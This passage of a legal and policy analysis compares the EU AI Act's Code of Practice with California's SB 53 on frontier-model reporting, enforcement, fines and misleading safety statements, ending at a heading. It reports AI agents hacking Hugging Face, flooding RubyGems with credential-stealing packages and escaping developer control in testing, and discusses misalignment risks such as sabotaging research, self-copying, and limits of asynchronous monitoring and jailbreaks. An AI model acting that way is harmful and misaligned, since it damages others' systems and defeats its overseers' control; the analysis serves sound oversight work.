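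The signatory then writes a model report for the specific model. The American laws have no full equivalent of this report. It must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and what circumstances would undermine that conclusion. It must also describe the evaluations and their results, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the results must be for the model "fully elicited", meaning that the testers tried properly to bring out its abilities.

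Suppose a company tests whether a model can help a novice make a virus. In California it could publish a paragraph saying that it tested for biological risk and found it acceptable. The AI Office should receive the score, the method, sample answers and the reasoning that links the score to the company's decision. A specialist could read the samples and conclude that the test was too easy, which nobody could do from the published paragraph.

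The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model, so the office may be reading about a danger when the public can already use the model.

The signatory must also keep both documents current. It must review its framework at least once a year and record how and why it changed. It must update the model report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a report update, it must finish that update before releasing the change. In California, a company can apparently change its framework first and explain the change up to 30 days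 later.

Companies' internal use of their own models gets less attention. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that the Code requires a model report to describe how the company has used the model, including in developing and evaluating other models, but that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what a company should disclose about such use. They suggest disclosing, for example, how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

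### What the public gets to read

Signatories must publish summaries of the framework and model report only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories need not publish a summary of the report for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe or safer compared with a model whose risks they have already assessed.

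The necessity condition lets companies publish little. A company could argue that the AI Office can assess the risk by itself, so a public summary is unnecessary. Critics could reply that outside researchers often find problems that regulators miss, but the Code does not settle who is right. This matters less for the largest companies, because California requires them to publish a framework and a transparency report anyway.

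### Incidents the act may miss

The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines apply only if the event is a "serious incident" as the act defines it. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It fits AI models badly because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and later applied it to models.

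OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 attack in which its models hacked Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the act's wording clearly required this, because "property" appears to mean physical objects and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but neither is binding. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

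The act applies mainly to models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, also took part and probably brought the incident within the act. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not disclosing the incident. The EU's reporting duty therefore has much the same weakness as California's, although the European regulator has at least published a broader interpretation.

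### How the Commission can enforce the duties

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, though the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The request can cover the required documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance. It must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. If the provider's lawyers answer on its behalf, the provider remains responsible for what they write.

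If the answers are insufficient, or if the European Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

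*Article 93* of the AI Act then lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. This resembles California's rule that a developer must keep to its own framework, except that the Commission reviews the offer before making it binding.

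In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily block a model's release if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, but investigative steps restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

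### A misleading answer is an offence of its own

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone suffered harm.

Unlike California's ban on false or misleading statements, European Union law lets the Commission choose the question. If the Commission asks for a test score, the developer can't reply with a vague phrase that nobody could disprove. Leaving out a second test with a worse result could make the answer incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

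The fault standards are closer than they look, because a negligent statement is unlikely to qualify for California's good-faith exception.

But the European rule covers only what a provider tells the authorities. The act's provisions on general-purpose models contain no general ban on false public statements about safety. If a company exaggerated its safeguards in a blog post and later answered the Commission truthfully, the post would not violate Article 101's rule on misleading information. The Commission also has to know enough to ask the right question, though it can check the answers by using its power to evaluate models.

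### How the maximum fines compare

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's run rate, which extends recent revenue over a full year, was above $40 billion. In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Both are unaudited press figures.

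| Annual revenue | EU maximum, at 3% | California's maximum for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| $70 billion | $2.1 billion | $1 million |

A company that earns $40 billion a year would take about 11 days to earn the EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion and about 13 minutes to earn California's maximum of $1 million. A 1-in-1,200 chance of paying the EU maximum has the same expected cost as paying California's maximum once for certain. The EU can therefore deter a company even if it enforces its rules much less often than California does.

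The table overstates what OpenAI could owe today. A fine in 2026 would depend on its turnover in 2025, when its run rate had just passed $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Even if turnover for the full year had been $20 billion, the fine could not exceed $600 million. Fines must also be proportionate, so the maximum is unlikely for a first offence. California's total could grow if a court counted many violations, but it would take 1,200 violations to reach $1.2 billion.

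The Commission has imposed large fines on American technology companies under other laws. It fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An order to withdraw a flagship model from the EU could cost a developer more than any fine.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

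The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

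Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal compliance talks. Borak, however, reports more than 30 recipients across both subjects, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said the Commission had not contacted every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

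The requests were headed "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies have to answer them. According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request under the act's separate rules for AI systems, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and requires the provider to supply the information, so a company that treated a request as optional because of its heading would be taking a considerable risk.

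On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He also raised the possibility of recalling models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models, etailment reports. By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48.

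No fine, withdrawal order or finding of infringement appears to have followed by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a first investigation under a new law, so this does not yet show that the Commission is reluctant to act. Its limited capacity may be a better reason to doubt that it can enforce the law. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that only 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety, and they have to read long technical reports from several of the world's best-funded companies.

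### Do confidential reports tell the regulator more?

Under Articles 53 and 55, the act's confidentiality rules cover the information that providers supply. Providers can therefore report details of a safeguard's weaknesses that would help attackers if published. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The testers found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed.

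However, those companies had volunteered to cooperate with testers who could not fine them. Model reports go to an office that can, so companies may write them with legal risk in mind. To reduce this fear, the Code states that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further, with a safe harbour that would protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report. This might bring in more reports, but it could also let a company escape punishment for serious negligence by reporting it in time.

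OpenAI's conduct gives little support to the idea that confidentiality alone makes developers candid. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack to both the public and the AI Office, and it did not report the RubyGems incident even in confidence.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging the companies or the regulator. The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests, so a customer can't find out whether its supplier received one or whether the supplier's answers were satisfactory.

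There is still a strong case for filing the full report in confidence, because no developer will publish everything the AI Office needs. That case is a much weaker justification for publishing almost nothing. The AI Office can compare a company's public summary with the unredacted report to check whether the summary is misleading. The Code would be more useful to the public if it required the office to make that comparison and announce the result.

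## When does a safety statement break the law?

California's SB 53 forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the European Union's rules for these models do not. The ban matters because a developer can publish a modest safety framework on time and still mislead readers about its safety work.

California's false-statement clause applies to every frontier developer. It bans statements that are "materially false or misleading" if they concern the catastrophic risks that the company's frontier models pose, or the company's handling of those risks. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its own framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

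### The clause word by word

The clause does not limit "statement" to the documents that SB 53 requires, so the word appears to cover blog posts, sales presentations, interviews and even the confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services. The clause binds the developer, not its individual employees, so a researcher's personal opinion posted online probably does not count as the company's statement, but a chief executive's answer to a reporter's question about safety probably does.

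"Materially" excludes trivial errors, but the act doesn't define it. The usual American test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about shareholder votes. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding how to vote. Under SB 53, the reader might be a customer, a legislator or someone who lives near a likely target, and a court would have to decide whose judgement counts. If a developer's limit on a virology test is 100 and it reports a score of 90, the error would matter to all of these readers if the true score was 130, but to none of them if it was 91.

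The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. If California's courts adopted that approach, a developer could not dismiss a concealed danger as immaterial just because it was unlikely, since the possible harm is so large.

A statement can be misleading without being false. For example, if a developer ran a bioweapons test five times and got a reassuring result only once, its announcement that the model had passed a bioweapons test would be true but misleading.

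The first prohibition covers only catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a developer could lie about how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice, or about a model below the computing threshold, without violating it. The second prohibition covers anything in the company's framework. If a framework promised a yearly security review by an outside firm, the prohibition would cover a false claim that the review had taken place, even if nobody could connect the missing review to a possible catastrophe.

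The exception covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. Good faith means that the developer honestly believed what it said. Reasonableness depends on what a careful developer would have said with the same information, and probably also on what it would have checked first. An executive who sincerely repeats a safety claim that nobody has verified may therefore get no protection.

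This makes the SB 53 clause resemble a negligence rule. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, is harder to enforce because it requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive or was at least reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter than SB 53. It makes a company that issues shares liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files before selling the shares, even if the company was honest and careful.

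### What the Attorney General would have to prove

To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that a large frontier developer made the statement, that the statement concerned a covered subject, that it was false or misleading, and that the error was material. The ordinary civil standard is that each point must be more likely true than not. The Attorney General would not have to show that anyone believed the statement, that it harmed anyone, or that the developer intended to deceive.

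The act does not settle who has to prove that the exception applies. Courts often place that burden on the party that relies on an exception. If they did so here, the company would have to explain what it knew and why it believed its claim, instead of waiting for the state to reconstruct its reasoning.

The main obstacle will usually be getting evidence. Unlike the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General can issue an investigative subpoena for a developer's records. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he served one on OpenAI on 30 September 2026. But something has to prompt an investigation, such as an employee's complaint, a journalist's report or a contradiction in what the company has published.

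How hard a statement is to disprove depends largely on what kind of statement it is. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What could show that it was false | Difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact | "Two outside laboratories tested this model before release." | Contracts, emails and test logs | Low, once the state has the records |
| Present state | "We monitor all internal use of this model." | System logs and testimony from staff | Moderate, because "monitor" can mean several things and systems change |
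| Opinion about risk | "We believe the remaining risk is low." | Evidence that the company believed otherwise or had no basis for its view | High |
| Promise | "We will pause training if the model passes our limit." | Evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise | Very high |

A promise is hard to challenge as a false statement because it may have been sincere when the company made it. But if the promise is in the company's safety framework, breaking it violates SB 53 directly, and the Attorney General does not have to prove that the company was insincere. The same promise therefore carries much less legal risk in a blog post.

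Some statements combine several kinds of claim. For example, "We comply with our safety framework" looks like a claim about the present, but its truth depends on the meaning of a framework that the company wrote.

### What securities law teaches about opinions and half-truths

No court appears to have interpreted the clause yet. Federal securities law offers the most developed guidance because judges have spent decades deciding when a company's statement is misleading. Those precedents do not bind a California court interpreting SB 53, which is worded differently and protects the public rather than investors, but lawyers on both sides will probably cite them.

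The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors claimed the statement had been false.

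The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It left investors three ways to challenge one:

- The speaker did not actually hold the opinion.
- The opinion contained a false fact. "Our product is the best because we hold the patent" is false if there is no patent.
- The speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful will normally assume that it made some meaningful inquiry, such as consulting a lawyer.

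The Court also limited the third challenge by saying that a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out the doubts would not necessarily make the company's opinion misleading.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that says it believes its model's remaining risk is low. The statement would be misleading if nobody had tested the model, or if the company did not disclose that its own safety team had concluded the opposite. One tester's disagreement would probably not be enough. SB 53 arguably reaches further than *Omnicare*, because Section 11 prohibits an untrue statement of a material *fact*, while the California clause does not contain the word "fact". But SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would still protect most honest opinions.

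*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company's silence about a risk to its business. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur kind that an international shipping rule was about to make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents, and its share price fell by about 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts. Investors argued that the silence was fraudulent because a separate regulation required companies to disclose known trends of this sort.

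The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not "pure omissions", in which the speaker says nothing on the subject. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it. Federal regulators could still enforce the disclosure regulation itself.

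SB 53 probably works in a similar way. A developer that never mentions a failed test in its blog posts has made no statement about it, so the false-statement clause is unlikely to apply. A large developer's transparency report is different because it must summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. If the report lists four reassuring results and omits an alarming fifth, the Attorney General could argue that the report does not comply with the act and that its summary is a half-truth.

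In a lawsuit filed in November 2026 under California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public, Xinhua reports. Whether that disclosure broke the law might depend on whether OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a full account, which would imply that there were no others, or only as examples.

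### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 seems to have come about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

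OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was so capable, but the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. On one test, which used simulated computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

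Everyone agreed that OpenAI had introduced safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, screened conversations, and restricted or banned suspicious accounts. The disagreement was about safeguards against misalignment, in which the model works against its developer, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, said the framework "probably" required such safeguards when the company used a High cybersecurity model internally on a large scale. The commentary was written long before anyone had a reason to use that interpretation against this release, but the word "probably" also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous.

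*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action as it happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal deployment.

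In the same section, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with a High cybersecurity rating needed misalignment safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to make this explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, and that substitute tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

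Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's research, reports that two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

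### What each reading of the framework implies

If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI's best defence fails. Its internal use of a High cybersecurity model without safeguards that met its own standard would violate its duty to follow its framework. Its claim to have activated "the associated safeguards" would also look misleading, because one set was missing. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the gap in the same document. A court would then have to decide whether an admission deep in a long technical report corrects the claim in its introduction.

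If OpenAI is right, the case depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company conceded that it had no robust test for this, and the evidence in its system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The model also sometimes gave up on Irregular's other challenges or asked for hints, against its instructions.

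Under *Omnicare*, OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked this ability would be an opinion. Calling it misleading would be difficult, because OpenAI disclosed that the conclusion was based on indirect tests. But if the conclusion was wrong, OpenAI would have broken its framework even on its own interpretation.

A court might also find the wording ambiguous. California's exception for honest and reasonable statements could then protect what OpenAI said, but it applies only to the false-statement clause. It doesn't excuse a developer that breaks its framework in good faith. The court would still have to choose a meaning for the disputed rule, and it might borrow the contract-law principle that an unclear term counts against the party who wrote it. That would give developers a strong reason to write clearly. Accepting the developer's later explanation instead would reward vague drafting.

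If the original wording required the safeguards, OpenAI's note changed the framework instead of clarifying it, and the 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material change would apply.

As of early December 2026, this dispute appears to have led to no penalty or official finding. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Some experts raised the same question in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The state's November lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, which OpenAI disputes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the AP and Xinhua reports describe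 a case about the hack and mention no claim under SB 53.

The state's silence does not mean that OpenAI was right. Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a release, so OpenAI acted on its own interpretation of its rule. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. His remark is fair, but the dispute shows that even this low standard is hard to enforce when the plan is unclear.

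### Does the ban reward silence?

A ban on false statements may also discourage true ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commenter argued that the clause gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews or on their websites, because a court might later call their statements misleading. The commenter thought this would matter most for claims that went against prevailing opinion, and drew a comparison with COVID-19.

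The exception only partly removes this worry. A sincere warning satisfies the good-faith condition, but it must also be reasonable, and a court may judge reasonableness by what most experts thought at the time. Suppose a developer honestly believed that its next model had a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, while most outside scientists thought the figure absurd. Its lawyers might well tell the chief executive to keep the estimate private, even though an Attorney General would have little reason to sue over it.

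Defenders of the clause replied that large developers cannot avoid the subject, because the law also requires them to publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of each new model. The commenter accepted that the benefits of these duties might outweigh the harm, but still argued that the incentive would remain for voluntary statements, such as those in podcasts and blog posts.

The reply works best for the transparency report, where a developer would violate the act either by staying silent about an assessment or by lying about it. But the developer can still choose how much detail to give, and saying only "Our assessment found acceptable risk" is much safer for the company than publishing a table of scores.

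The reply is also much weaker outside the transparency report. Voluntary statements may be the public's only source of information about models that a company uses only internally, and about the dangers of smaller developers' models. But smaller developers face no civil penalty under SB 53 for a false statement, so they should have little incentive to stay silent.

OpenAI's system card offers some evidence against the fear that developers will stop disclosing safety problems. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that testers had found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting round a safeguard across a whole range of harmful requests. It also reported 132 cases in which its screening program failed to block material it should have blocked. One document from one company can't show how the law affected the industry's candour, particularly since OpenAI had published system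 cards before. But the Midas Project could make its case partly because OpenAI had admitted the limits of its monitoring, so a company lawyer could conclude that the next card should admit less.

A legislature could make the law less likely to deter honest warnings by prohibiting only statements that understate a danger. Companies could then exaggerate their models' capabilities to impress investors, but that seems less harmful than suppressing a real warning, and securities law already prohibits some of this exaggeration. To reduce vagueness, the law would have to specify which facts a developer must report.

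### Making an executive sign

Officer certification adds a named person's signature to a company's statement. Its best-known form comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company must sign its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, they certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over its disclosures.

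Section 906 requires a second certification. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

The signature is meant to make executives check a report before it is published. An executive who has to certify a report has a personal reason to ask how the company knows it is true, and may ask managers further down to sign for their own parts. The signature also makes it harder for the executive to claim later that nobody had mentioned a problem.

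The evidence that certification changed conduct is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but increasingly managed earnings through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. The act also introduced stricter audits and a new audit regulator at a time of intense public scrutiny, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification.

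Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, came closer to isolating the effect of certification. They studied a separate 2002 order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission told executives of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Share prices barely reacted, whether or not executives certified on time. Investors apparently learned little from the oaths, although this does not show whether the executives became more careful.

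Criminal penalties have also proved hard to apply. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act's certification provisions. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. Even with his signature on the certification, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew.

American nuclear regulation puts the duty on the company instead. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.9, the information a reactor operator gives to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the records it is required to keep must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The operator must also notify the Commission within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires the report.

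The word "complete" goes beyond SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements. An operator that submits nine accurate inspection results but omits a significant tenth result has broken the rule, and the Commission doesn't have to show that the nine created a false impression. The text has no exception for good faith, although the Commission can consider an honest mistake when setting a penalty. A completeness rule would suit the confidential summaries that developers send to California, because confidentiality gives them less reason to withhold information. It would be harder to apply to public documents, which have to leave some things out.

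In July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested requiring a frontier AI developer to name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for its safety framework, confirm before each release that it had put the framework into practice, and publicly certify that it complied. The proposal also included a ban on "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance, civil penalties for material violations, and 30 days for companies to correct a violation.

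The proposed certification is weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley's because the company would certify its own compliance, and the proposal does not expressly require the named officer to sign or answer personally for a mistake. SB 53 requires no such certification. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

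The 30-day correction period could encourage developers to fix errors quickly. But it would also let a company make a first false statement with almost no risk of penalty, since the company could wait until someone discovered it and then correct it. By then, customers might have relied on the statement for months. A better rule might protect only companies that report their own errors before an investigation begins.

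Certification before release could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Before confirming in writing that OpenAI had met every requirement for a High cybersecurity model, an officer would have had to decide what the disputed passage meant, and a careful officer might have insisted on amending it first. But an officer who shared OpenAI's interpretation could have signed in good faith, giving the public another confident assurance of compliance while the rule remained unclear.

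## How could a developer comply in form and evade the substance?

A developer can comply formally with SB 53, meeting every disclosure duty and telling no lies, while withholding what legislators wanted to learn and leaving readers unable to judge whether its models are dangerous. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles for governing frontier AI and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intent". The act also requires developers to carry out their stated intentions and summarize their test results, so that conclusion is too harsh, but it fairly describes the weakest documents that would satisfy the act.

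The table lists nine routes to such documents, with the wording in AGORA's copy of the act that leaves each one open.

| Route | Wording in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Make commitments too vague to breach | The framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Keep the firm promises in a separate document | The developer publishes "a frontier AI framework", and no rule says which of its policies belong in it |
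| Rewrite the framework before a promise takes effect | A material change needs only publication and "a justification", within 30 days |
| Redact | Developers may cut what is "necessary to protect" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Present a new model as a minor update | Only a new or "substantially modified" model needs a report, and the developer decides what is substantial |
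| Publish late | Internal-use summaries can follow "another reasonable schedule" |
| Choose tests that cannot show danger | The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer" |
| Report results without the method | The transparency report contains "summaries" |
| Keep the model inside the company | "Deploy" means making a model available "to a third party" |

### Promises that nobody can break

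Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the institute said these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Outsiders could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leadership could override the company's Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

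The table compares four real commitments, some of which would be much easier to prove broken than others. Anthropic's two come from the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). xAI's comes from its August 2025 framework, which predates SB 53.

| Commitment | Could anyone show a breach? |
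|---|---|
| OpenAI will not release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently minimized the risks | Hardly. "Sufficiently" has no measure, and OpenAI is the judge |
| Anthropic will publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible | With difficulty. Someone would have to read the full text and dispute each cut |
| Anthropic will give outside reviewers a private version of those reports | Yes, by asking the reviewers |
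| xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Yes, from the test logs |

xAI's limit is a number, so a prosecutor with the logs could check it in an afternoon. But xAI chose the restricted questions. The same document would also have accepted a model that was dishonest in just under half of its answers on a standard honesty test, which is a precise commitment and a very weak one. Numbers make a breach provable, and someone outside the company still has to judge whether they are strict enough.

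### Two documents, only one of them binding

These four commitments come from the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document for the law.

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 December 2025. According to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), it was the first major technology company to publish such a plan. OpenAI (2026) announced its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI designates it as the company's framework under California law and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice, and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and, according to OpenAI, includes "internal practices that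 go beyond current legal requirements".

This arrangement simplifies administration because one short document can satisfy several laws. But it also leaves the stricter promises outside the document that the company must obey. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a passage in the Preparedness Framework. If the dispute arose again now, OpenAI could first argue that the passage was never part of its legal framework, unless the new document repeats it.

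The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the Preparedness Framework fits SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would answer that the act requires a company to publish one framework and that it has said which document that is. No court appears to have decided the point. A legislature could settle it by adding a sentence that counts any published policy on catastrophic risk as part of the framework.

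The false-statement clause covers both documents in the meantime, but it rarely reaches a sincere promise that the company later breaks.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

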